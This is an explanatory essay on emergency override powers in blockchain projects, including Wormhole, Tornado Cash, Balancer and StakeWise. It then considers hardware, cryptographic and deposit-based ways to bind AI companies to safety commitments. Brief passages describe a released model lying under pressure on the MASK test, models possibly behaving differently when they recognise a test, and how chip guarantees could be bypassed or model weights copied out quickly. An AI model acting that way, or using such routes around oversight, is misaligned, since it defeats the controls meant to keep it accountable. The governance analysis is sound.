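Token-holders' votes did not restrain World Liberty. According to Economides's *Billionaire Justin Sun Sues Trump-Backed "World Liberty Financial" Over Improprieties*, Sun alleges in his complaint that the company disabled voting for 3 billion of his tokens, and in November 2025 gave itself the power to move anyone's tokens. The restraint came from a court case, in which the company agreed in a May 2026 filing not to destroy or reassign Sun's tokens, although the agreement lapses if the company wins certain motions.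 On Steem, Sun had escaped a freeze by replacing the people who imposed it. He could not do so here because the power came from holding a key, not from holding an elected office.

### A court order and the Wormhole thief

Governments have intervened in smart contracts by ordering the holders of such keys to act. In February 2022 a thief took about 120,000 ether, worth $325 million, from Wormhole, a bridge between blockchains. The trading firm Jump Crypto, which backed the bridge, replaced the money. A year later the thief was using much of the stolen ether as collateral for loans on MakerDAO, and managed the loans through an application called Oasis.

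1. The thief signed up for an Oasis service that adjusted loans automatically when prices moved. This required giving an Oasis contract permission to act on the thief's accounts.
2. Oasis could replace that contract if four of its 12 key holders signed.
3. On 21 February 2023 the High Court of England and Wales ordered Oasis to take all necessary steps to retrieve the assets.
4. The same day the key holders gave a new address temporary authority, and it used the service's permission to transfer the thief's collateral, worth about $225 million, to new accounts.
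5. The recipient paid off the loans of about $78 million and kept the rest. Reporters identified it as Jump.

MakerDAO's rules did not change, and Ethereum's validators processed the transfers like any others. The override group was four people and a judge who could compel them. Oasis gained only safety from punishment for disobeying the court. It said it had kept its access only to protect customers from attacks, and had learned from security researchers just a few days earlier that the access could be used in this way. Honest customers of the service had been exposed to the same power without knowing it.

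### Tornado Cash: when no single company can comply

In August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to use. Circle blocked about $75,000 of its dollar token, USDC, at the listed addresses, according to Elem and Talmon. But in 2020 the developers of Tornado Cash had given up their power to change its main contracts, so nobody could be ordered to switch them off.

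The pressure moved to the people who choose which transactions go into a block. Most Ethereum validators get ready-made blocks from specialist builders through intermediaries called relays. Several relays, including the largest, began excluding blocks that contained transactions involving the listed addresses. By late November 2022, such relays supplied up to 79% of Ethereum's blocks in a day. Validators who used them avoided legal risk and lost little income, because the excluded transactions paid only small fees.

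The effect on users was small, however. If a fraction f of blocks exclude a transaction and a block appears every 12 seconds, the average wait is

12 / (1 − f) seconds

If 79% of blocks exclude a transaction, it goes through after 57 seconds on average. If 99% did, it would take 20 minutes on average. To stop it completely, validators with most of the stake would have had to reject other validators' blocks for containing it. They did not, and by mid-2023 the share of blocks from filtering relays had fallen to about a third, as validators moved to relays without a filter.

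Tornado Cash's survival under US sanctions is some of the best evidence that code can hold against a government. It depended on contracts that nobody could change and a blockchain on which a minority of validators was enough to let a payment through. In November 2024 a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not sanction the unchangeable contracts because nobody owned them, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The developers remained easier to reach than the program, and in 2025 a jury convicted one of them, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

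### Tether's freeze

In January 2026 Tether froze $182 million of its dollar token, USDT, at five addresses on Tron. Elem and Talmon link the money to PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company, which has been under US sanctions since 2019. Tether uses the token's built-in freeze function when law enforcement asks, so the freeze did not break a promise.

One company could do this within a day, and the sum was about 0.1% of all USDT. Tether keeps most of its reserves in US government debt, and losing access to that market would hurt it far more than angering a few customers. The number and independence of Tron's validators made no difference to the owners of those five addresses.

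### When leaving protects the losers

Whether users' freedom to start a separate chain restrains a powerful group depends on what the new chain does with the group's own coins.

Suppose a group owns a share g of all the coins and seizes a further share s. Its opponents start a copy of the chain with the old balances, and a fraction e of the currency's total value moves there. If the copy includes everyone's old balance, the group ends up with

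(g + s) × (1 − e) + g × e = g + s × (1 − e)

This is always more than g unless all the value moves, so the seizure still pays. If the copy leaves the group out, as Hive left out Sun, the group has only (g + s) × (1 − e). Suppose the group holds 20% of the coins, seizes another 5%, and half the value moves to the copy. The group ends up with 22.5% if the copy includes it and 12.5% if the copy leaves it out. If it is left out, the seizure loses money once more than a fifth of the value moves.

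Hive's coin was often worth more than Steem's in the months after the split, so leaving protected most of those who went. But by the time of the seizure in May 2020, they had already carried out their threat to leave and had no other threat to make.

| Who lost | Did leaving for another chain protect them? |
|---|---|
| Steem's users and old witnesses | Largely. They kept their coins on Hive, but 64 accounts lost their coins on Steem. |
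| Sun, on Hive | No. He kept his coins on Steem, where much of the value had gone. |
| Asano, on Juno | No. Few others would have joined a chain that restored his coins. |
| Sun, at World Liberty | No. A copied token would carry no connection with the company. |
| The Wormhole thief | No. Closing the Oasis permission in time would have worked, but a copied chain could not bring back the collateral's value. |
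| Owners of the frozen USDT | No. Tether would not pay dollars for tokens on a copy. |

Leaving for a new chain works if many users go together and the currency's value comes from its users, so it doesn't help a lone victim or holders of a token whose value depends entirely on a company's backing. It also creates a new override group, because someone has to set the opening balances on the new chain. Hive's founders used that power against Sun and against people who had only voted for his side.

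## Whether a commitment should allow for emergencies

On Sui, the power to freeze accounts helped users recover stolen money. World Liberty Financial used a similar power to lock the tokens of an investor it was in dispute with. Anyone who writes a commitment in code has to decide whether to include such a power, knowing that its holders could use it for either purpose.

Suppose Ana means to lock her founder's tokens until 2027 but types 2072. If her program has no emergency clause, nobody can correct the mistake. If it has a clause that lets any four of seven friends open the lock, they can correct it, but they can also open the lock early in return for a share of what she makes by selling. Her investors know this when they buy, so they will pay less from the first day, even if the friends never use the clause.

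People demand a rescue during a crisis, but at other times they distrust anyone able to carry one out. Elem and Talmon call this the immutability–intervention paradox. Projects have mostly argued about it case by case, so Elem and Talmon proposed a formula for comparing the options.

### What an emergency power costs

The formula gives the expected cost of an arrangement m, such as "three key holders can pause the program" or "token-holders must vote first":

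ExpectedCost(m) = CentralizationCost(m) + Σ Pr[h] × (Time(m) × DamageRate(h) + BlastRate(m))

- **CentralizationCost(m)** is the value a project loses because people trust it less when somebody holds the power. The project bears this cost even if nothing ever goes wrong.
- **Pr[h]** is the chance of an incident of type h, such as a theft through a bridge. The sign Σ means adding up the results for every type.
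- **Time(m) × DamageRate(h)** is the time needed to contain the incident multiplied by the money lost per hour.
- **BlastRate(m)** is the harm the response does to bystanders, such as people who cannot trade during a pause. Despite its name, it is a single sum per incident.

Here is an invented example, covering one year and one type of theft. A thief takes $2 million per hour, and any response disrupts other users at a cost of $1 million. Giving the power to a few key holders costs $10 million in lost trust, and they act in half an hour. Requiring a vote costs only $1 million in lost trust, but the vote takes 72 hours. If p is the chance of a theft during the year, the expected costs in millions of dollars are:

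Key holders: 10 + p × (0.5 × 2 + 1) = 10 + 2p

Vote: 1 + p × (72 × 2 + 1) = 1 + 145p

The two are equal when 143p = 9, so the vote is cheaper until the chance of a theft passes about 6.3%.

Elem and Talmon prefer a middle option, a committee with limited powers. If a committee would cost $4 million in lost trust and act in 75 minutes, its expected cost would be $(4 + 3.5p) million.

| Chance of a theft during the year | Key holders | Committee | Vote |
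|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10.0 million | $4.0 million | $2.5 million |
| 6.3% | $10.1 million | $4.2 million | $10.1 million |
| 20% | $10.4 million | $4.7 million | $30.0 million |

The committee is the cheapest option once the chance of a theft passes about 2%. But it costs less than the key holders almost entirely because of the $4 million figure, which nobody knows how to measure for a real project.

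Elem and Talmon estimate the cost of lost trust by multiplying a project's market value by a discount rate and by (1 − s), where s is the average tone of online comments on a scale from −1 to 1. For a project worth $1 billion and a discount rate of 1%, the cost is $10 million when comments are neutral. It falls to $7.9 million at +0.21, the score they found for StakeWise. But they did not measure the discount rate, and scoring the wording of posts does not measure how much less people paid for a currency. The samples were also small, with 20 posts for most incidents and three for Gnosis Chain, and people who comment after a rescue may include those who just got their money back. Elem and Talmon accept that the formula's costs are better treated as "structured thinking tools" than as quantities a designer could estimate with confidence.

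The formula also assumes that a thief keeps taking money at a steady rate. If the program in the example held only $20 million, the thief would empty it in ten hours, and the vote would remain cheaper until the chance of a theft reached 47%. If the thief could take everything in one transaction, even half an hour would be too slow, and the key holders' speed would save no money. The formula also leaves out some ways of recovering money. Euler, a lending application with no emergency pause, lost $197 million in March 2023 and recovered funds by negotiating with the attacker.

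Abuse by the people who hold the power is counted as part of lost trust rather than separately, so it is easy to overlook how the risk grows. Suppose the key holders could move all $500 million in a program, and there is a 1% chance per year that they steal it or someone steals their keys. The expected loss is $5 million a year, half of the $10 million in the example. If deposits grow to $2 billion, the expected loss rises to $20 million at the same 1%, and the chance itself probably rises because stealing now pays better. A designer who estimated lost trust when the program was small would still be using $10 million. The expected loss is much lower if the key holders can pause the program but cannot take anything from it.

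### Balancer's expired pause power

Balancer had this milder kind of power. Its users deposit tokens in pools, which traders use to swap one token for another. A pause stopped trading, but users could still withdraw, and nobody else gained access to their money. According to Balancer's *Emergency Pause*, nobody could pause the main contracts of V2, its second version, after the first three months, when it "becomes unstoppable".

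Later pools could be paused only in the six months after Balancer released their design, so nobody could ever pause a pool created in the seventh month. Balancer's 2024 proposal, *Payload PR*, argued that the ability to pause every affected pool would have prevented all the losses from a theft in 2023. It introduced a new design, version 6, with a pause window of four years. It admitted that somebody might coerce Balancer's token-holders or key holders into pausing the pools and then removing everyone's right to restart them. As a safeguard, any pause ends automatically six months after the window closes. Pools of the previous design, version 5, kept their original window, which had already expired.

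On 3 November 2025 an attacker exploited a rounding error shared by Balancer's version 5 and version 6 pools, so the theft offers a natural comparison between pools that somebody could pause and pools that nobody could. Rekt's *Balancer* reports that automated controls run by the security company Hypernative started within 20 minutes of the first alert. A minute later, every version 6 pool that Balancer could pause had stopped trading. AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack* says the pauses protected $19.3 million, which large depositors then withdrew. Balancer could not pause the version 5 pools, so it could only watch or try to get the money out before the attacker did.

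The comparison is not perfect. According to Check Point Research's *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation*, most of the exploit ran while the attacker was installing a smart contract, whose setup code made more than 65 tiny trades. A pause 20 minutes later could not have saved the pools emptied in that first transaction, even if their pause windows had still been open. An open window would have helped only the version 5 pools that the attacker reached later or not at all.

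Some of those pools stayed in danger for a long time. *Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*, by Xeonus and 0xDanko, lists $3.9 million that friendly hackers rescued, mostly in return for a 10% reward. Balancer and the security firm Certora also emptied older pools that nobody had attacked yet, saving another $4.1 million. The block numbers in the proposal suggest they did this about nine days after the theft. If the window had been open, Balancer could have stopped trading in those pools on the first morning.

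The pause power expired as promised to version 5's users, but they gained little from it. The expiry protected them only from an interruption in trading, because the pause power had never allowed anyone to take their money, and it removed a defence against theft. We can't tell from one attack how often that trade-off turns out badly, but the version 6 pools had the same bug and fared better.

Elem and Talmon conclude that such a power should expire only after a project has passed certain tests, such as a formal proof of its code or a long period of offering rewards for bugs without receiving a serious report. The second test might not have helped Balancer. It had released the version 5 design in July 2023, and several firms had audited its code, yet the error remained until an attacker used it. A proof would be more reliable, but only if someone had thought to state the property that the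 rounding error broke.

### Opposite reactions to the same theft

The stolen tokens included osETH and osGNO, which StakeWise issues to people who stake their coins through it. DL News' *Balancer hacker loses $20m after StakeWise uses loophole to take back funds* explains how StakeWise recovered them. Seven people managed a wallet that owned the two token contracts on behalf of StakeWise's token-holders. Ownership let them appoint a "controller", an account that could create or destroy tokens in anybody's wallet.

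1. The seven appointed their own wallet as a controller.
2. They destroyed the osETH and osGNO in the attacker's wallet.
3. They created the same number of tokens in wallets that belonged to StakeWise.
4. They cancelled the appointment.

This recovered about $20.7 million, including all of the stolen osGNO and 73.5% of the stolen osETH. No bystander lost anything. But the signers could have done the same to any customer, and so could a thief who tricked enough of them.

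A month later, StakeWise's token-holders voted on whether to give up the power. StakeWise's *Renounce osETH & osGNO Token Contract Ownership From the DAO Address* called the arrangement "a dangerous setup for all kinds of attacks". The seven would keep only the ability to block malicious decisions. The proposal acknowledged that nobody could ever appoint another controller, so the tokens could gain few new features. It recommended waiting on Gnosis Chain until one planned feature was ready, which left customers there exposed in the meantime. DefiLlama's *StakeWise* shows that all the votes were in favour when voting closed on 12 December 2025.

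The voters gave up the power only after it had been used to recover the money, so they sacrificed less than they would have in October. Renouncing it is still a much stronger promise than a pledge by the seven to behave well, because once the owner of a contract renounces ownership, nobody can take it back.

By contrast, Balancer's token-holders voted in January 2026 on a proposal from Hypernative to let the company's software pause pools in Balancer's newest version, V3, across eight blockchains and, in the worst case, the central contract on each chain. DefiLlama again records no votes against. Hypernative was asking for a bigger role for a service it sells, and a false alarm from its machine-learning models would stop honest people from trading.

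The two votes are consistent because a dishonest holder could abuse the two powers in different ways. StakeWise's signers could take any customer's tokens, whereas Hypernative's software can only stop activity. But if somebody steals osETH again, StakeWise will have no way to take it back, and a pause at Balancer will not recover money that has already left.

The lending project MakerDAO once had a far more drastic power. Its Emergency Shutdown Module was a last resort that would close the whole system, unwind every loan and return the collateral to users. MakerDAO's successor, Sky, has abandoned the mechanism. Elem and Talmon say such powers are hard to maintain because unwinding everything takes immense coordination and somebody might trigger them maliciously. A trader who had bet on Maker's collapse, for instance, could have profited by setting off the shutdown. Elem and Talmon found no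 major application that had carried out a full shutdown by vote during a crisis, so nobody knows how well one would work.

### Limiting the power

Designers can limit what the holders of an emergency power can do with it. ENS, a project that gives Ethereum accounts readable names, had a treasury so large that buying enough votes to loot it could have returned up to three times the cost. ENS set up a council that can cancel a decision before it takes effect but cannot start or alter one, so a corrupt council could obstruct the project but not rob it. The emergency committee of Curve, a trading application, can stop new CRV tokens from going to particular pools but cannot freeze deposits or withdrawals. However, a narrow power may be too weak. StakeWise recovered the stolen tokens only because its signers held a broad one.

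A delay before an override takes effect gives users warning and time to leave. It also gives thieves more time, as The DAO's two-week review period did in 2016. Delays therefore suit powers to move money or rewrite rules better than the power to pause.

Lido, a staking service, lets a committee pause some of its contracts in an emergency without waiting for token-holders to vote. Lido's *GateSeal* describes this as a "panic button". Each button works once, pauses only the contracts on a fixed list for at most 14 days, and expires within a year even if unused. During the pause, token-holders can investigate and vote on a repair. At worst, a corrupt committee could use a button to block withdrawals for two weeks, unless token-holders ended the pause sooner.

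Lido's developers deliberately made the pause button inconvenient: it expires and somebody has to set up a new one, so the committee cannot keep the power just because nobody acts to remove it. They later added an exception because two weeks might be too short under a new, slower voting system. If that system has left its normal state, a second contract can extend the pause until token-holders lift it. The extension does not depend on the committee, but it makes the 14-day limit less certain.

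Published criteria address a different problem, the favouritism that some users saw in Gnosis Chain's fork. In January 2026 the project's co-founder Friederike Ernst listed factors that might decide future cases, including the type of attack, its novelty, whether anyone had audited the application, and the share of the chain's deposits affected. Elem then proposed that GnosisDAO set a threshold for each factor, combine them into a score and publish the method before the next theft. Publishing the method in advance would make the override part of the promise that users accept when they deposit money. But thieves could also use the thresholds to avoid an override, for example by taking 4.9% of deposits if validators had promised to act only above 5%.

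### Temporary powers that persist

Governments have faced the same choice for much longer. Elem and Talmon draw on the political theorists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino, who describe a traditional justification for emergency powers, that they should remove a threat and restore ordinary government as soon as possible, as a Roman dictator was supposed to do. Many constitutions add limits. Poland's, for example, requires emergency measures to be a last resort, proportionate to the danger and based on powers explicit in law. StakeWise's rescue would have had trouble meeting the last requirement, because it relied on ownership that DL News calls a loophole.

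Temporary powers can also outlast the emergency. Israel has repeatedly renewed its state of emergency since 1948. Some Israeli laws may remain valid only while the declaration is in force, so lawmakers have a reason to renew it rather than replace those laws. Something similar could happen on a blockchain if applications or insurers came to depend on a committee's power to pause. Lido's expiry date would still force a vote every year, but the vote might become a formality.

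Code can enforce an expiry date more strictly than a parliament can. While the attacker was emptying Balancer's version 5 pools, nearly everyone involved would have voted to reopen the pause window, but no vote could reopen it. The deadline bound only the pools that already had it, though, and Balancer lengthened the window in later designs, first from three months to six and then again in V3. According to Balancer's *Vault Constants (defined in code)*, the V3 central contract's window is four years, and an individual pool's can last until 2106, the latest date its 32-bit clock can hold. People who moved their money to each new design accepted a weaker promise from Balancer.

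## Whether code could bind an AI company

AI companies have also replaced safety promises with weaker ones, as Balancer did with its pause window. They mostly make these promises in policy documents, which they can rewrite themselves. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause development when the downsides of keeping it began to look too great, and xAI released a model that broke a limit the company had published days earlier.

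### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 as a set of if-then commitments. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to add stronger protections against misuse and theft. If it couldn't add them in time, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026). The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same level of danger without them, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the danger and pressed the US government to regulate.

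In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, the company separates the measures it plans to take whatever others do from those it recommends to the whole industry. Of the industry-wide measures it writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations:

1. Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
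2. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then wait until its own protections are as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is when a pause would cost Anthropic the most.

Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It also said that governments had acted slowly and that one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone.

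Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave his reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, but was responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". He thought the old promise distorted the company's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher lines would have forced a damaging pause, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. He also didn't expect any leading AI company to slow down significantly because of such a policy, and preferred to admit this in advance.

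Mowshowitz agreed that admitting it early was better than breaking the promise on the day of a release. He and other critics objected that people had relied on the promise, some when deciding whether to support the company. They mostly did not argue that Anthropic should pause just because it had said it would. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. In his view, the promise benefited the employees by making it socially acceptable to work there.

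Anthropic's old policy was a weak promise from the start, because anyone who read it could see that Anthropic might change it. The critics are right that people took it as a stronger promise than the one Anthropic had written, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, also describes it as a commitment to pause. A small group can override the policy. The chief executive and one designated officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, the fourth revision in less than five months.

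The old policy did change Anthropic's behavior while following it required little sacrifice. Karnofsky credits it with getting many departments to cooperate on blocking requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and doubts they would have done so otherwise.

### xAI's limit on lying

xAI, which makes the Grok models, had set a limit that anyone could check. In its *Risk Management Framework* of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) made it a condition of deployment that a model lie less than half the time on MASK. This test asks a model a question neutrally, then asks again in a situation that puts pressure on it to lie. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it.

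xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), published six days later, reported a rate of 71.9% for a model that xAI was releasing. xAI wrote that the result did "not currently pose serious concerns" because it had built the model for programming and didn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. Elsewhere in the document, xAI acknowledged that customers could use the model for general chat.

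The limit contained no exception for programming models, and according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI never directly acknowledged the breach. Brittney Gallagher, who writes about the Midas Project's monitoring of AI companies' promises, thinks the exception is also hard to defend. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, she writes that losing control of a model is arguably a greater risk when it acts as an agent, as programming models do. She reports that a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit.

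xAI was using a modified version of the test by April 2026, according to its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026). In the framework that took effect on 30 June, xAI (2026) promises to release models only if it judges the risks "acceptable", and the framework's section on loss of control contains no numerical limit.

xAI's rule was exact and its own measurement showed the breach, so the failure had nothing to do with vague wording. Nobody outside the company could stop the release or make it expensive. California's law SB 53 now requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but Gallagher notes that the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, as Fortune reported from a securities filing. At that rate the company takes in $1 million in less than eight minutes.

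### A deposit that the company loses

A smart contract could impose a much larger penalty without waiting for a court. Suppose an AI company promises not to release any model that lies in at least half of its answers on a particular test.

1. The company sends a deposit to a smart contract that holds it for two years.
2. Before each release, an independent laboratory runs the test and signs the result with its private key.
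3. The laboratory also reports each release. If the model failed, or if the contract has received no signed result, the contract sends the deposit to an address from which nobody can spend.
4. If two years pass without a breach, the company gets its money back.

Under such a contract, xAI would have lost its deposit over a score of 71.9%, whatever it said about programming models. The program would have applied the penalty even if the company had a good excuse.

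A smart contract can't observe a laboratory or a product launch, so it depends on whoever reports them. The company can't be trusted to report on itself, because it would have billions of dollars at stake. A panel of seven experts, any four of whom could declare a breach, would be harder to corrupt. Anthropic already looks for outside reviewers with no financial interest in it and with reasons to be candid. According to Anthropic's page on the policy, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to approve the choice of reviewers since April 2026.

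Even honest experts would struggle to apply Anthropic's promise, because the contract requires a yes or no and the biology tests were inconclusive. A large deposit would also shift onto the panel the pressure that Karnofsky described, since its members would know that one disputed judgement could cost a company billions.

Where a forfeited deposit goes also matters. If a charity received it, the charity would gain by persuading the experts to find a breach. It could also agree to return part of the money to settle a dispute, much as the third party in Schelling's house sale could cancel the bet. Destroying the deposit removes both problems.

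### How large the deposit must be

Let G be what the company gains by breaking its promise, R what it expects to lose through lawsuits and damaged trust, and q the chance that the panel reports the breach. A deposit D deters the company if

q × D + R > G, or D > (G − R) / q

Suppose Anthropic has a new model ready, but keeping its promise would delay the release by six months. At its third-quarter rate, it would take in $34 billion over that period. If it would lose a fifth of that from customers leaving for a competitor, G is $6.8 billion. For simplicity, let R be zero.

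| Chance that the panel reports the breach | Deposit needed | Share of one quarter's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $7.6 billion | 44% |
| 50% | $13.6 billion | 80% |
| 10% | $68 billion | 400% |

These figures are rough because they measure lost revenue, not lost profit. A delay would save some costs, and Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter. But customers who leave may never come back.

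The deposit would also have to grow with the business. A year earlier, Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion, so a deposit equal to 80% of it would have been $1.1 billion, about a twelfth of the $13.6 billion required now. The contract could require regular top-ups and treat a missed payment as a breach, but someone would have to report the company's revenue to it. If raising money costs the company 10% a year, locking up the current deposit would cost it $1.36 billion a year, even if it kept every promise.

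At ether's price in early November 2026, $13.6 billion would buy about 6 million ether, or 5% of the supply. If the contract destroyed that deposit, most ether owners would have a reason to refuse a fork like the one that reversed the theft from The DAO, even though the thief took a smaller share of the supply. Restoring the deposit would make their own ether less scarce, as unlocking the Parity wallets would have. A deposit in a dollar token would be less secure, because the token's issuer could freeze it.

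The override group is therefore mainly the panel. Declaring a breach takes four of its seven members, so the company can prevent a declaration by persuading any four to stay silent. If the deposit is in a dollar token, the group also includes the token's issuer. Governments can pressure experts and issuers within their borders.

A smart contract could deal with Anthropic's complaint that it can't bind itself alone. It could accept deposits from five companies, take effect only when all five have paid, and return the money if any has not paid by a deadline. No company would have to commit before the others. A sixth company could still stay out and overtake the rest, and Karnofsky thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity.

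A deposit sets a price for a breach but doesn't prevent one. A company that expects a new model to win it the whole market would forfeit $13.6 billion and release the model anyway.

### Chips that refuse forbidden work

A hardware-enabled guarantee would prevent the forbidden act instead of penalizing it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes it as a tamper-proof enclosure and a "guarantee processor" added to an AI chip, where the processor can report how the chip is used or enforce rules on its use. Tegmark and Omohundro's cap on training would need hardware of this kind.

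A short design memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), explains how the parts could work together:

1. A company's program must pass through the guarantee processor before the AI chip can load it.
2. The processor examines the planned calculation. It can add up the number of operations, for example, and check whether the company has a valid licence for a run of that size.
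3. It exchanges authenticated messages with the processors on other chips, so the company can't hide one large training run by splitting it into small ones.
4. If the program obeys the rules, the AI chip receives it and the processor monitors the work. Otherwise the program never reaches the chip.
5. If someone opens the casing, a wire mesh or radio sensor detects it and the device destroys itself, perhaps with a tiny incendiary charge. The charge could go off when the power fails, so cutting the power would not disarm it.

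The destruction matters because a promise about the future has to hold even against people who no longer care about getting caught. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, say that a seal that shows signs of tampering is enough to check what a chip did in the past, but that to enforce rules about later use, the device must disable the chip before an attacker can get around them.

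The processor can enforce only rules that it can check from technical information, such as a limit on the number of operations. Misuse is harder to check because it often depends on what people do with a model's answers. The memo suggests building a standard safety test into large training runs. Such a test might have caught xAI's 71.9%, although xAI warns that a model may behave differently if it recognises the test.

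### Who signs the rules

The rules are in firmware, the basic software that controls a device, and somebody must be able to update them as AI changes. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes that a few major countries or groups of countries act as approvers. Each holds a signing key, and a chip accepts new rules only if all of them have signed. Rules expire after, for example, three months, but a majority of approvers can extend them. If the approvers neither replace nor extend the rules, the chips lock. With three approvers, their powers are as follows.

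| Approvers acting together | What they can do |
|---|---|
| One | Block any new rule |
| Two | Extend the old rules, or refuse to extend them and lock every chip |
| Three | Replace the rules with any others |

An AI company can't sign off on changes in this scheme, so its chief executive and board couldn't raise a training cap however much they stood to gain. This makes the cap a much stronger promise than a policy the board can revise. The approvers can override the cap, but the company can only lobby them.

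The expiry date keeps chips up to date, but approvers could abuse it. If an approver had secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips, it and one partner could refuse every update until everyone else's chips locked. If one signature were enough to extend old rules, an approver could publicly agree to a stricter rule while secretly extending the old one for its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs, so that the approver can't issue two conflicting sets of rules. They leave the details to later research.

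They also discuss having the chips fall back on a basic set of permissions instead of locking. Small computing clusters could run anything, and other chips could keep running models that the approvers had already judged safe. A failed negotiation would then stop new training without shutting down hospitals' software, which would reduce the approvers' power to extract concessions.

### The chip maker and the owner of the chips

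Approvers share power only if nobody can bypass the signatures. On current AI chips, the manufacturer usually signs the firmware. Petrie and Aarne think new firmware could make existing chips require regular authorization from the manufacturer or a regulator, which would be faster than building new hardware. But the manufacturer could then lift the restriction alone. An attacker with physical access could also make an unprotected chip run unsigned firmware by disturbing its voltage at the exact moment it checks the signature.

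For purpose-built devices, the manufacturer could hide a flaw in the design or add one during production. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose that inspectors take one in every 1,000 finished devices at random and examine it in detail. If a manufacturer compromises n devices, the chance that at least one ends up in the sample is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The inspection has a 63% chance of finding a compromised device if there are 1,000 of them, and a 0.1% chance if there is one. So it is a reasonable defence against a secret training project, which needs thousands of chips, but a poor one against theft, because a thief may need only one compromised device to extract a model.

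Whoever physically holds the chips has the most time to attack them. An AI company with 100,000 devices could destroy hundreds while learning how to open one safely. Inspectors could count the missing ones, which is one reason the designers still want inspections.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in devices would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in leading AI work, counting from when a manufacturer starts on the design. Adding devices to existing chips would be faster, but those devices might be easier to detach. Petrie and Aarne guess that the industry might tolerate an extra cost of 20% if governments strongly supported the plan, compared with 1% or 2% in ordinary circumstances.

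### Splitting the key to a model

Someone who can't stop a company from training a model might still control who uses it. If the company encrypts the model's weights, nobody can run the model without the key, and several people can share control of that key.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The designer picks a straight line that has height 7 at position 0, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each person one point on it. The heights at positions 1, 2 and 3 are 10, 13 and 16. Any two points determine the line, so two people can work back to 7, but one person can't because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing about the key. To require k people instead of two, the designer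 replaces the line with a curve that takes k points to determine.

If there are n holders and k must cooperate to unlock the model, then n − k + 1 can keep it locked by refusing. With seven holders, a designer can choose among these arrangements:

| Shares needed to unlock | Holders who can unlock the model | Holders who can keep it locked |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Any 2 | Any 6 |
| 4 | Any 4 | Any 4 |
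| 6 | Any 6 | Any 2 |

A company that wanted to prevent a hasty release would choose six and give at least two shares to people it doesn't employ. In its 2024 security plans, Anthropic described requiring several people to authorize access to its model weights. That protects the weights from a thief or a single dishonest employee, but it can't bind Anthropic if the company chooses everyone who authorizes access.

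The larger weakness is that a model can't run while encrypted this way. Some machine must assemble the key and decrypt the weights, and whoever controls that machine can copy them. The company could also have kept a copy from training, before the key was divided. Shared keys therefore bind the company only if secure hardware encrypts the weights from the start and never releases them unencrypted. The memo suggests such a setup, in which only approved devices can decrypt the weights. The override group then includes anyone who can open one of those devices, as well as any group of key holders large enough to unlock the model.

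Copying a model is quick once somebody has access. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters at two bytes each, takes up 810 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send it out of a data centre in about 11 minutes. Karnofsky reports that Anthropic put much of its effort into limiting how fast data can leave its systems. At 10 megabits per second, the same copy would take seven and a half days, which gives security staff time to notice. The limit does little to stop the company itself, because its managers can raise it or have someone carry out a disk.

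### What a government can do

A government may not need a key to make a company withdraw a model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which stayed unavailable until 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). An executive order that month had described the government's framework for early access to models as voluntary. Anthropic's policy gives its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust a say in what the company promises, but neither could keep the models available.

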